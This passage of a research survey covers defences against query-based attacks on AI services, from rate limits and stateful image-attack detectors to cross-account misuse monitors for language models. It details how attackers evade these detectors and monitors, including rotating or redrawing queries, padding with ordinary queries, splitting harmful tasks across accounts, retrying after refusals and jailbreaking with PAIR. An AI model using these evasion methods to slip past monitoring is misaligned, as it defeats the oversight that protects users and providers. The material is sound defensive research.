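Checking identities or payment cards makes accounts harder to obtain and can make it easier to link accounts that belong to the same user. MITRE recommends that providers verify users' identities before letting them use a model. OWASP suggests making extra accounts harder to create through measures including multifactor authentication and CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. If a service can't reliably identify its users, OWASP suggests using network addresses or device characteristics instead.

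These checks require some effort from honest customers, usually only once, and make them give up some privacy. They also exclude people who lack the required document or card. A small site may lose more from visitors put off by a passport check than from attacks, but a company selling access to a powerful language model can ask more of its customers.

Criminals can pay to get past identity checks. MITRE's catalogue describes ProKYC, a tool that researchers at Cato CTRL found on sale to criminals. It creates false identity documents and matching videos of a face, and its sellers market it for getting past the checks used by cryptocurrency exchanges. Criminals who use a stolen account avoid the check because the account's owner has already passed it.

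In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule for providers of "infrastructure as a service", or rented computing capacity. According to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024), US providers and their foreign resellers would have to verify the identities of foreign customers and report on the use of their products to train large AI models. The Secretary of Commerce could grant exemptions and restrict customers from particular countries. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security compared the identity checks with "know your customer" rules in other industries.

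The proposal imposed no immediate duties. Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* gives 29 April 2024 as the deadline for comments, which the department would consider before issuing a final rule. AGORA, a public archive of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not final in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, with text collected in March 2025.

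Even if it were in force, such a rule would affect only a small part of an attack. Foreign attackers would find it harder to rent American machines anonymously, but the rule would not require a photo-sharing site to identify its uploaders. An attacker could also send the queries from an ordinary computer or through a provider in another country. The rule might matter more to an attacker who needs many processors to train a surrogate model.

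### What official guidance recommends

The July 2026 version of MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which also lists defences, recommends limiting both the number and the rate of queries. It advises providers to combine limits on bursts and simultaneous queries with longer-term quotas. A single limit leaves gaps. VirusTotal, for example, allows four requests a minute and 500 a day. The per-minute limit alone would allow 5,760 requests a day, while the daily quota alone would let someone send all 500 at once.

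MITRE suggests applying query limits to users, devices or whole customer organisations, and watching for people who rotate accounts or use stolen ones. It warns that the limits may not stop attacks that need few queries or that use a model on the attacker's own machine.

OWASP recommends capping both the number of queries from each user and the total from all users. The total cap is the only volume limit that an attacker can't avoid by opening more accounts. But anyone who uses up the total also shuts out every other customer, so an attacker could use the cap to disrupt the service.

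To choose a limit, OWASP suggests estimating how many queries an attack needs and calculating how long it would take under that limit. In its example, an attack with 10,000 queries at one a minute takes about a week. The method is sound, but the result depends on the estimate. OWASP expects evasion to take thousands of queries when the attacker knows nothing about the model. Square Attack needed an average of 73 against an undefended network that returned its scores, which would take about an hour and a quarter at one a minute. A provider that plans for thousands of queries could therefore set its limit far too high.

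For language models, OWASP's guidance on unbounded consumption also recommends limiting input size, restricting disclosure of the model's probabilities, and monitoring for unusual use. Neither OWASP, MITRE, nor NIST's taxonomy presents limits on query volume as sufficient.

### How many models outsiders can query

Limits on queries matter only for models that outsiders can query, and many companies use AI in internal systems that take no input from the public. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), by Grosse and colleagues, compared the assumptions behind six well-studied kinds of attack with the answers of 271 people who work with AI in industry. All six were possible in practice, but researchers often assumed that attackers had access to information that companies seldom reveal. The sample is too small to give reliable figures for particular industries,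 and the answers reflect how staff see their own systems. A survey like this can indicate how often an attack would be feasible, but not how often anyone attempts it.

Rate limits cannot protect some models. If a company installs its malware detector on customers' computers, an attacker can buy a copy and test files on it as fast as the machine allows. Partly for this reason, MITRE advises companies to consider keeping models on their own servers, which reduces an attacker's access. The drawback is that customers then depend on a network connection and have to send their files to the company.

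OWASP's list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models gives a more recent indication of what practitioners worry about. Unbounded consumption was tenth in the 2025 edition and, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, sixth in the 2026 edition, behind risks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a model's input. In the announcement from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity describes the new edition as the first to compare the community's ranking with a large body of real incidents.

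The rise does not necessarily mean that model extraction has become more common, because unbounded consumption also covers overloaded services and excessive bills, which can happen without anyone trying to copy a model. OWASP's 2023 list had separate entries for "model denial of service" and "model theft". Unbounded consumption combines the two, so readers can't tell from its rank which of them moved the entry up. HITRUST, a security certification body, cites both 2023 entries as sources for one of its requirements.

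## Laboratory tests of detecting an attack from its query history

Most evasion attacks send many near-copies of a single image, so a stateful detector can distinguish an attacker who uploads a thousand versions of one war-film frame from a customer who uploads a thousand holiday photographs. A rate limit can't, because it only counts queries. Attacks that search on a private surrogate model are the main exception, because they don't send those near-copies to the service.

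Attackers find it hard to avoid sending near-copies of the same image. If an altered image may be at most a distance ε from the original, any two images within that limit are at most 2ε apart. Estimating a gradient also requires querying slight variations of one image. Li and colleagues, who developed the Blacklight detector, found that consecutive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than randomly chosen ImageNet photographs. Even Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, whose first queries can be far from the original, change the image in small steps.

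### Counting the accounts an attacker uses up

Chen and colleagues designed their detector for a service that keeps a separate history for each account. It handles each new image in four steps:

1. A neural network called an encoder converts the image into 256 numbers.
2. The detector finds the 50 earlier queries from the same account whose numbers are closest, and averages their distances from the new query.
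3. If the average is below a threshold, the detector raises an alarm.
4. The provider closes the account, and the attacker has to open another to continue.

Chen and colleagues trained the encoder on pairs of images to produce similar numbers for a picture and a rotated, cropped or brightened copy, and different numbers for two unrelated pictures. They didn't use the simpler method of comparing pixels directly because a slight rotation changes most of a picture's pixels while leaving it looking the same.

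The threshold was set so that 0.1% of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would cause an alarm if they arrived in random order. Averaging over more neighbours allowed a more sensitive threshold at the same false positive rate, but the benefit levelled off at about 50 neighbours. Using more neighbours also delays the first alarm, because the account must already have that many queries in its history.

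The tests used label-only attacks on CIFAR-10 that could change each colour value by at most 0.05. In the table, each alarm counts as one lost account, and the averages cover only successful attacks.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Accounts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural evolution strategies, unmodified | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary Attack, unmodified | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
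| Natural evolution strategies, brightness of each query altered | 55% | 13,500 | 264 |
| Natural evolution strategies, each query redrawn by a neural network | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
| Surrogate trained on answers to nearby queries, any wrong label | 14% | 8,192 | 82 |

In the first three rows, an account lasted about 51 queries, the minimum possible with this detector. Altering the brightness therefore did nothing to hide the attack. That version lost fewer accounts than the unmodified one because Chen and colleagues had also changed its settings to use fewer queries. Redrawing each image hid the attack better, and accounts lasted about 138 queries. Against a detector that compared pixels instead of encodings, an attacker who redrew each image would have lost only 12 accounts.

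Altering one tiny picture would cost about $20 in query charges plus $97 for 97 accounts, at an illustrative price of $1 per account. An attacker could instead keep a single account and wait for old queries to expire. If the provider kept queries for 100 hours, waiting 97 times would take more than a year.

Closing an account at the first alarm is also harsh on customers who send many queries, even at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate.

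An attacker who is banned immediately also learns which query caused the alarm. Chen and colleagues suggest closing accounts only at certain query counts, each 10% higher than the last. The attacker then learns less about the detector and gains at most 10% more queries per account, so their best attack would still need about 88 accounts.

The detector protects a service only when the attacker needs a particular picture to be misclassified. The CIFAR-10 classifier got about 8% of ordinary images wrong, so an attacker who would accept any mistake could expect to find one after submitting about 13 unrelated pictures. These pictures would not resemble one another, so they should not set off the detector.

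### Comparing fingerprints across all accounts

If a detector keeps a separate query history for each account, an attacker can abandon each account after 50 queries and never trigger an alarm. Blacklight instead compares each query with earlier queries from all accounts. It reduces each image to a short fingerprint to make these comparisons fast.

Blacklight sorts colour values, which usually range from 0 to 255, into bins 50 wide, so if an attacker raises a value from 120 to 130, it treats the value as unchanged. It then arranges all the values in a row and takes every run of 20 consecutive values, or 50 for large photographs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 such runs. A hash function converts each run into a long number that looks random, and changing a single bin in the run produces a completely different number. Blacklight keeps the 50 largest hashes as the image's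 fingerprint.

Moving one colour value into a different bin changes at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so most of the fingerprint usually stays the same. Blacklight rejects a query if its fingerprint shares more than 25 of its 50 hashes with any earlier query's fingerprint. The account stays open, so a false alarm blocks only one picture from an honest customer. The hash calculation includes a secret random value, so attackers cannot compute fingerprints themselves.

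Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on four image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It detected every attack, usually within two to seven queries, although Boundary Attack took 19 to 48. It recognised at least 95% of the queries in each attack except Boundary Attack, where it recognised as few as 62%. When Blacklight rejected the queries it recognised, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Its false positive rate was below 0.1%.

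On CIFAR-10, the detector of Chen and colleagues recognised less than 2% of attack queries, and 78% to 100% of attacks succeeded. The share is low because the detector is designed to raise at most one alarm per 51 queries. The comparison also assumes that attackers can freely replace lost accounts. A HopSkipJump attack of median length (957 queries) would still have used up about 18 accounts, which may matter more to the attacker than the share of queries detected.

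Blacklight needs little computing time or storage. Comparing one photograph pixel by pixel with a million earlier ones took 23 minutes. Blacklight could check a fingerprint against 100,000 others in a few milliseconds, and the time hardly grew with the size of the history. Each fingerprint takes up 1,600 bytes, so a service with 10 million queries a day would need about 16 gigabytes to store one day's history.

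Attacks that use very few queries are harder to detect. Li and colleagues simulated more efficient attacks by keeping only ten queries from each recorded attack. Blacklight still detected more than 90% of three kinds of attack, but only 48% of Boundary Attacks and 31% of label-only attacks using natural evolution strategies. Comparing queries with earlier ones cannot detect an attack that succeeds on its first query. Square Attack did so on at least half of the images for one ImageNet network.

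Blacklight also detected fewer attacks when the attacker could make larger changes. When the permitted change was four times as large, it detected only 40% of HopSkipJump attacks. Requiring 15 matching hashes instead of 25 did not improve the detection rate and raised the false positive rate to 0.74%.

### Model extraction and malware

Other kinds of input and attack leave different traces. Monitors for language models group similar requests, while PRADA, a detector for model extraction, checks how the distances between queries vary. According to *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023), PRADA assumes that the distances between ordinary queries follow a bell curve and raises an alarm if a statistical test shows that the observed distances do not. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker can add dummy queries to restore the bell curve.

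SEAT, a later detector that looks for similar queries, forced attackers to use up to 65 accounts to copy one model, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023). This method works against attackers who send many altered copies of the same inputs, as Papernot and colleagues did with digits. An attacker who uses a large collection of unrelated photographs would be much harder to distinguish from an ordinary customer.

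Attackers cannot change malware by tiny amounts, as they can a photograph. Rashid and Such describe each program by a list of features that are either present or absent, such as the use of a certain system function. An attacker can add hundreds of harmless features at once, making two versions of the same malware look very different, but has to keep the features that do the damage.

Their detector, MalProtect, therefore combines several measurements. One compares the newest query with the most similar earlier query. If programs in the training data differ by 100 features on average and the new query differs from that earlier one by only 10, the score is (100 − 10) / 100 = 0.9. Other scores rise when a query shares unusually many features with an earlier one, contains unusually many features, or does not fit the patterns of ordinary programs. A small model combines the scores to predict whether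 an attack is under way.

Rashid and Such report that MalProtect cut the evasion rate by more than 80% on Android and Windows malware. It pools the last 10,000 queries from all users, so switching accounts does not help an attacker. They also tested an adaptive attacker with complete knowledge of the system and report that it could not achieve significant evasion.

When MalProtect raises an alarm, it answers "malware", which hides the detector from the attacker. But a false alarm can label an honest developer's program as malware, and nothing in the answer shows that the classifier never examined it.

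### Adaptive attacks and the limits of similarity

In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe an adaptive attack from 2023 that raised success rates against such detectors from almost 0% to 99% or more. In their own tests, which used four image collections and six ways of searching for an altered image, attacks succeeded on average 78% of the time against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA, a similar detector that smooths each image before computing its fingerprint.

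Attacks sometimes evaded detection simply by rotating, shifting or rescaling every query. Against Blacklight, these changes gave an average success rate of only 8%, but Boundary Attack used them to succeed on 96% of face photographs. Blacklight's developers had tested such changes on CIFAR-10 and detected every successful attack. A detector that works on one image collection can therefore fail on another.

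Making the detector more sensitive has a cost, which Hooda and colleagues analyse mathematically. They start with a simplified detector that divides the space of images into bins and raises an alarm when two queries fall into the same one. Let f be the false positive rate, and let p be the probability that a random nudge moves an image from the centre of its bin into another bin. Then

detection rate ≤ 1 − p(1 − f).

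If p is 20% and f is 0.1%, the detector can recognise at most about 80% of the nudged queries. Reaching 85% would require a false positive rate of at least 25%. Larger nudges increase p and lower the limit. Wider bins would reduce p but put more unrelated photographs in the same bin.

Hooda and colleagues prove a similar bound for detectors that use a distance threshold, but it is loose for photographs. A random nudge of about 0.01 per colour value moves an ImageNet picture by a distance of about 4, while two unrelated photographs whose values typically differ by 0.3 are about 116 apart. In principle, a threshold between these distances could catch almost every nudge with few false alarms. The bound therefore does not rule out a good detector, and the results depend on how well the detector's fingerprint reflects those distances.

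In tests with up to a million images, Blacklight and PIHA both raised more false alarms when set to detect more attack queries. On ImageNet, both performed poorly when the nudges exceeded 0.01 per value. Larger nudges also gave the attacker a worse estimate of the gradient, so avoiding detection made the search less effective.

### Looking at whole sequences

The detector in *Query Provenance Analysis* examines groups of related queries. It links each new query to the most similar earlier one, if the two are more alike than most unrelated images, and adds up the similarities within each connected group. If an attacker keeps each query 40% similar to the most similar earlier one, below Blacklight's threshold of 50%, then after 100 queries the group has 99 links and a total score of about 40. Two holiday photographs that happen to be 40% similar score only 0.4. A statistical test picks out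 groups with unusually high scores, and a neural network then examines how their queries connect.

This reduced the average success rate of the 2023 attack to 4%. The detector needed about 20 queries to recognise an ordinary attack, compared with five for Blacklight, which left it vulnerable to attacks that need very few queries. The adaptive version of Square Attack still succeeded on 20% of CIFAR-10 images, sometimes within ten queries.

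Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, look at how one query changes into the next. If xᵢ is the current query, the latest change is δᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁. Their detector, GWAD, calculates the cosine of the angle between consecutive changes:

cos θ = (δᵢ₋₁ · δᵢ) / (|δᵢ₋₁| × |δᵢ|).

An attacker using natural evolution strategies tests nudges in opposite pairs. Relative to the image at the centre, four queries might be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The changes between them are (−2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, −2). The cosine between the first two changes is −2 / (2 × √2), or about −0.71, and the cosine between the last two is the same. A photograph has so many colour values that two random nudges are almost always nearly perpendicular, as in this example. The attack therefore produces −0.71 repeatedly, whatever the picture shows, while ordinary queries give widely scattered values.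 GWAD uses a neural network to recognise such patterns in the last 256 cosines.

GWAD detected at least 99.4% of the attack sequences it checked and recognised two attacks that were not in its training data. The 2023 attack succeeded 5% of the time when combined with Square Attack and never with the three other methods that Park and colleagues tried.

Mixing ordinary queries with the attack was more effective. Detection stayed at 100% with up to 1.5 ordinary queries per attack query, but fell to about 80% with two and almost to zero with ten. Park and colleagues added a screening step that discards any query whose outlines do not resemble those of a recent one. This restored detection to more than 99%, even at ten to one.

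The screening step compared each query with the previous 100, and changing this number reportedly made little difference. On a service with many customers, however, other customers' queries would fall between the attacker's without any effort from the attacker. At Google Cloud's default limit, one busy project could send 100 queries in about three seconds, enough to replace all the queries used for comparison. Analysing each account separately would avoid this problem, but an attacker could then divide the search among several accounts.

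The results against the 2023 attack are encouraging, but they do not show how well these newer detectors would work against an attack designed to evade them. The 2023 attack can adjust to the answers it receives, but its designers built it to evade detectors that compare individual queries. An attacker who knew that a detector measured groups or angles could try to disrupt those patterns instead.

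### False alarms in ordinary traffic

Attacks are rare on most services, so even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a service receives 10 million legitimate queries and 1,000 attack queries a day. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% raises 10,000 false alarms a day. Even if it catches all 1,000 attack queries, about 91% of its alarms are false.

The detector in *Query Provenance Analysis* recognised 96% of attack queries and had a false positive rate of 0.04%. In its tests, where 1% of traffic came from attackers, 98% of its alarms were correct. On the service in this example, the same rates would produce 960 correct alarms and 4,000 false ones, so only 19% of alarms would be correct.

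Whether this many false alarms is acceptable depends on how the provider responds to them. Rejecting 10,000 legitimate pictures out of 10 million may be tolerable. If a person spends a minute reviewing each of the 11,000 alarms, the reviews will take more than 180 hours a day. Closing an account at every alarm could drive away thousands of customers a day.

Requiring several alarms from the same account would help a great deal if false alarms were independent. If the 10 million queries came from 100,000 customers who sent 100 each, five false alarms in one day would happen to some customer only two or three times a year. An attacker who sent 1,000 queries from one account would easily reach five alarms, but one who spread them across 250 accounts would cause only four alarms per account and stay below the limit.

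False alarms are not independent, though, because some customers regularly send near-copies. A security camera may produce thousands of almost identical frames, and a photographer may upload a burst of pictures taken within a second. The table shows false positive rates for different kinds of legitimate images. The first four rows come from Park and colleagues, and the last comes from *Query Provenance Analysis*. A dash means the source gives no figure.

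| Legitimate images | Blacklight | PIHA | GWAD | Query provenance analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs in random order | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.03% | – |
| Street scenes from a moving car | 2.17% | 1.43% | 0% | – |
| Infrared images taken from the air at night | 16.92% | – | 1.29% | – |
| Heads in consecutive film frames | 25.47% | 26.19% | 17.99% | – |
| Frames from videos of faces | 31.68% | 23.66% | – | 0.23% |

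Blacklight's false-positive rate on film frames was about 160 times its rate on shuffled photographs. A provider that chose a threshold using varied photographs could therefore reject a quarter of a video customer's queries. When Blacklight compares queries across all accounts and thousands of people post the same popular picture, it gives every copy the same fingerprint and treats all but the first as part of an attack. These tests do not measure that problem.

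*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) uses the classifier's confidence scores, or soft labels, to distinguish attacks from legitimate near-copies. The detector first collects similar queries, then examines how the classifier's score for the first image's category changes over the sequence. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores tend to follow a trend. Lee and colleagues expect the scores of camera images to fluctuate without a trend, and they use a standard statistical test to tell the difference. The provider can use this method even if it shows users only labels, because the classifier calculates the scores anyway.

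For both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Lee and colleagues tested 100 attack sequences and 300 legitimate ones, including camera images and noisy copies of a single picture. Their detector caught every attack and raised no false alarms. Blacklight also caught every attack, but raised an alarm for at least 96% of the camera sequences. Adjusting Blacklight's settings eliminated the false alarms but reduced detection to 53% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and 41% on ImageNet. Lee and colleagues' detector may have more difficulty with scenes that change gradually, such as a sunset, because the scores for these scenes could also follow a trend.

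The evidence that this detector can withstand adaptive attacks is limited. The 2023 attack never succeeded within 50,000 queries, but Lee and colleagues tried it on only 20 images from each collection and tested only the first stage. Their version of the attack also never beat Blacklight on CIFAR-10, whereas in *Query Provenance Analysis* the same two search methods succeeded 82% and 98% of the time. Differences in the attack's settings may explain this gap, so the result is weak evidence that the detector would stop a stronger version.

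### The privacy cost of a query history

A query history is cheap to store. Chen and colleagues calculated that a customer who sent 1,800 queries a minute for 100 hours would generate 5.5 gigabytes of encodings, which the provider could store for at most $0.14 a month. Privacy is a more serious concern, because a photo-sharing site would keep information about pictures that users may have deleted or that it refused to publish.

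Storing encodings or fingerprints reveals less than storing the pictures. But an encoder gives similar pictures similar numbers, so anyone with access to the encoder and the history could search for images that resemble a given photograph. Blacklight's hashes are harder to interpret, although someone who knew the secret value could still check whether a particular picture was in the history. The provider needs the pictures to review an alarm by hand, so it has to keep them for a while or judge the alarm without them.

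Deleting the history sooner protects users but shortens the time an attacker has to wait. Blacklight's developers considered an attacker who stops after each rejection and resumes when the provider clears the history. On CIFAR-10, their fastest such attack needed an average of 1,092 resets to alter one image, which would take about three years if the provider cleared the history daily. Clearing it hourly would cut this to about 45 days, and clearing it weekly would extend it to 21 years. An attacker could work on many images during the same period.

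## Monitoring across many accounts: experiments and mathematical limits

Requests to a language model are harder to compare than images. The altered pictures in an evasion attack differ by small amounts of colour, but an attacker can reword a question until it shares hardly any words with the original, so the provider has to compare meanings. Legitimate users also often send similar requests. Hundreds of students may ask how to sort a list before a homework deadline, and a company's software may send one template from several accounts. Although twenty near-copies of a war-film frame are suspicious by themselves, the provider has to judge what a group of similar text requests is for before treating it as suspicious.

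An attacker with several accounts can also use them for a decomposition attack, which splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless and then combines the answers. Image filters seldom face this problem, because someone who wants to post a banned picture has to submit that picture.

Even within one conversation, a monitor catches more decomposition attacks if it can read the earlier messages. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 artificial conversations between users and AI agents, language models that can take actions such as running programs or sending email. A monitor that judged the agent's latest action from the current message alone caught 78.4% of the attacks, with false alarms in at most 10% of harmless conversations. Giving it the whole conversation so far raised the detection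 rate to 94.3%, and asking it about the overall purpose instead of the latest action raised the rate to 95.6%.

The monitors were much worse at timing their alarms. Pramod and colleagues counted an alarm as well timed if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. The monitor with the best timing raised well-timed alarms in about half of the decomposition attacks, and the one that caught 95.6% did so in only 17%. Most of the badly timed alarms came before the first harmful step.

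The benchmark cannot rank detectors that work across accounts, because each attack in it takes place within a single conversation. It does suggest that a provider loses context by judging accounts separately. If every piece of a task arrives from a different account, a monitor that reads one account at a time has no more context than one that reads a single message. Pramod and colleagues make the same argument about tasks divided among several agents.

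### One monitor for all accounts

The monitor that Brown and colleagues proposed in May 2026 gathers evidence from all accounts while users wait for their answers. It handles each request in five steps:

1. A language model reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model converts the same text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
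3. The monitor compares this list with the average list of each existing cluster of requests. The request joins the most similar cluster and shifts its average slightly, or starts a new cluster if none is similar enough.
4. If neither the request nor its cluster is suspicious enough to need a review, the request goes ahead.
5. Otherwise, a second language model reads the request together with the most suspicious earlier ones from related clusters, and decides whether to allow it.

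The similarity between a request's list e and a cluster's average c is their dot product, e · c. Real lists contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose that a cluster about databases has the average (1, 0), a cluster about travel has the average (0, 1), and a request needs a similarity of at least 0.7 to join a cluster. A request at (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.8 to the database cluster and 0.6 to the travel cluster, so it joins the database cluster. A request at (0.6, −0.8) has similarities of 0.6 and −0.8, both below 0.7, so it starts a new cluster.

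Clusters keep the monitor fast. If a service has sorted 100,000 earlier conversations into 1,000 clusters, each new request takes 1,000 comparisons instead of 100,000.

The monitor decides whether a cluster needs a review by removing duplicates and adding up the highest suspicion scores. For example, if the four highest must total at least 2, four different requests that score 0.55 each trigger a review together, although none would alone. The instructions to the second model describe suspicious steps spread over several sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one session.

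A provider can also improve the scoring in step 1. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to read a language model's internal calculations while the model runs. At a setting meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the classifier detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. Running the classifier on an extra processor reduced the main model's output by only 0.6%.

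### Results in simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues tested their monitor on hacking exercises, which they treated as forbidden for the experiment. A program split each exercise among separate conversations with a language model. A conventional monitor, which judges one conversation at a time, caught almost every attack that stayed in a single conversation but only about 20% of the split ones.

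They then hid the divided attacks among ten or a hundred times as many legitimate conversations, taken from records of coding agents and web chats. In the larger test, 272 harmful conversations would be mixed with 27,200 legitimate ones. Both monitors used the same language model, so they differed mainly in whether they combined evidence from several conversations.

| Legitimate conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Legitimate conversations with a refusal |
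|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | All accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | All accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | All accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The new monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. By one measure, attackers completed 25.4 harmful steps before detection, instead of 37.2. Part of this gain comes from catching more attacks, because Brown and colleagues counted a missed attack at its full length.

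The extra delay was negligible for about 99% of requests. The rest go to the second model and have to wait for its decision. People whose work resembles an attack, such as security engineers, would presumably wait most often.

Brown and colleagues report that the advantage over the conventional monitor persists but narrows when legitimate traffic becomes very large. The table shows that attacks become harder for both monitors to catch, but it doesn't show the narrowing clearly, partly because the tests used different false positive rates. At a real company, attacks probably make up far less than one conversation in a hundred.

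A false positive rate of 1.47% would interrupt 14,700 conversations a day on a service with a million legitimate ones. This rate is closer than it looks to the per-query rates of other classifiers, because a conversation can contain many queries. The final version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers refused 0.05% of ordinary queries. If those refusals were independent, they would interrupt about 1.5% of 30-query conversations.

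Six people also spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. They made more than 100,000 attempts from 1,159 user identities. The monitor caught 82% of the sessions in which they tried to deceive the second model. They found that the monitor could put parts of one attack into neighbouring clusters, which delayed a review. Ambiguous requests also stayed in its memory too long and caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the monitor to examine several related clusters at once and to rank stored evidence by how suspicious it was.

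Unexpectedly, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people tried variants of the same jailbreak from several accounts. But Brown and colleagues say that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

### A test against repeated probing

An automated attack on a safety classifier sends many variations of one request, much like the near-copies that detectors built for image classifiers look for. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, November 2026) tests a version of the same clustering design against such attacks.

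In this version, a second language model reviews a cluster as soon as it has five different members. If the model classifies the cluster as harmful, the service blocks it and every later query that joins it. If not, the model reviews the cluster again at 11 members, then at 23, 47 and so on. The cluster roughly doubles in size between reviews, so one that grows to 1,000 queries needs only eight reviews.

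Sabolić and colleagues ran two standard attacks on 35 harmful requests, most of them chosen because they were hard to get past a classifier. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the search behind the UK AI Security Institute's cost figures, was allowed 250,000 queries per request. It succeeded on 77% of the requests against a stateless classifier and on 0% against the clustering defence. PAIR, an older automated attack allowed 9,600 queries per request, fell from 80% to 9%. The attacks' queries were so similar that they fell into a few clusters, which the defence soon blocked. After that, the attacker received the same answer to every query and could not use the answers to improve the attack.

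These rates depend on each side's effort. PAIR succeeded on about 26% of the requests with better settings and on 49% with ten times the budget. Sabolić and colleagues then improved the instructions to the classifier that judges individual queries, which reduced the stronger PAIR attack's success rate to 0% on 15 requests without more false alarms. Attackers who adapted to the clustering defence regained success rates of up to 100%.

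Sabolić and colleagues write that such a defence must group the attack's queries together, judge the group correctly, and spare legitimate users. The similarity threshold creates a conflict between grouping attacks and sparing users. A low threshold gathers more legitimate requests into large clusters, which the second model may flag, while a high one scatters an attack over many clusters. The defender has more freedom in judging the groups, because the second model runs much less often than the first and can therefore be more capable.

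In this test, the clustering defence blocked 3.5% of legitimate users' queries, ten times the 0.35% that the stateless classifier blocked. The blocks would fall mostly on people who ask about a subject whose cluster the service has blocked. Sabolić and colleagues expect a higher rate in real use because they had removed borderline requests from the legitimate traffic. An attacker can also deliberately raise this rate. The researchers raised it by 5.2 percentage points with 250 queries, 0.1% of the traffic.

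The experiments used the researchers' own implementations, built from general-purpose language models, rather than a company's deployed system. A classifier trained for the task might make fewer mistakes, and a defence that links queries by something other than similarity might have different weaknesses.

### Why a service cannot tell one actor from several

In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, published in August 2026, Sun, Zhao and colleagues proved a limit on any method of comparing requests. The limit applies to decomposition attacks in which the service cannot link the attacker's accounts and ordinary users also ask for each piece of the task.

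Suppose three new accounts each request a different common piece of code. One person might control all three accounts and assemble the answers into a harmful program outside the service. Or the accounts might belong to three unrelated programmers who each need one piece. The text of the requests, their timing and the account details can be identical in both cases. A service that decides using only this information must treat the cases alike, so it either gives the single actor every piece or refuses an innocent programmer.

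Analysing the requests more thoroughly does not remove the problem, because embeddings, suspicion scores, draft answers and the model's internal calculations all come from the same requests and are therefore the same in both cases. A classifier like that of Alfano and colleagues may identify a request's purpose more accurately, but it cannot determine who will combine the answers.

The service can still stop the attack by refusing one necessary piece to everyone. Sun and colleagues calculated what this costs when an attacker gets one attempt at each piece and the service cannot distinguish the attacker's requests from legitimate ones for the same piece. The lowest attack success rate that any policy can guarantee for every task is

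max(0, 1 − B/D),

where B is the average number of legitimate requests that the service is willing to block. To find D, count the legitimate requests for the least popular piece of each task and add up these counts.

Suppose there is only one task, and legitimate users request its three pieces 10, 20 and 50 times. Refusing the piece with 10 requests stops the attack while blocking the fewest legitimate requests, so D = 10. This blocks 12.5% of the 80 legitimate requests. If the service is willing to block only 1% of them, or 0.8 requests on average, it can refuse that piece just 8% of the time, and the attack succeeds the other 92% of the time.

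### Recognisable groups and retries

The service can stop the attack while refusing far fewer legitimate requests if it recognises its users. Suppose that all ten legitimate requests for the least popular piece come from one engineering team, whose accounts the service can link to one another. The service could refuse the first request for that piece from any unfamiliar group and allow later ones from the same group. An attacker who tried only once from a new account would get nothing, and the team would lose one request instead of ten.

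Sun and colleagues calculated the same contrast for 91 tasks and 11,393 legitimate requests. When legitimate users came in stable, recognisable groups, the service could stop every attack by blocking about 0.80% of legitimate requests. It had to block 17.54% when each user appeared through a new group, as the attacker did. They also tried 800 random arrangements between these extremes. When the service could block at most 1% of legitimate requests, the median attack success rate was 80%, and the rate was between 36% and 91% in most arrangements.

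This defence treats new customers as suspicious, which burdens the legitimate ones. It also depends on the attacker giving up after one refusal. If the attacker tries again, the service has to keep refusing, so legitimate new customers are refused repeatedly too. With recognisable groups and a 1% limit on blocked requests, the attack success rate rises from zero with one attempt to 37% with two and 92% with sixteen.

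A simpler calculation shows why retries matter so much. If each attempt at a piece independently passes with probability a, an attacker who needs n pieces and can make R attempts at each succeeds with probability

[1 − (1 − a)^R]^n.

If an attacker must succeed at all three pieces of a task and each attempt at a piece has a 50% chance of working, the attacker succeeds 12.5% of the time with one attempt per piece and 91% with five.

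The attacker also learns more from each decision than the provider does. When the provider refuses a request, the attacker learns that it failed, but the provider does not learn whether an attacker or a customer sent it. In simulations, attackers who learned from these decisions had a median success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for those who never changed their approach.

### Tests with a cap on blocked customers

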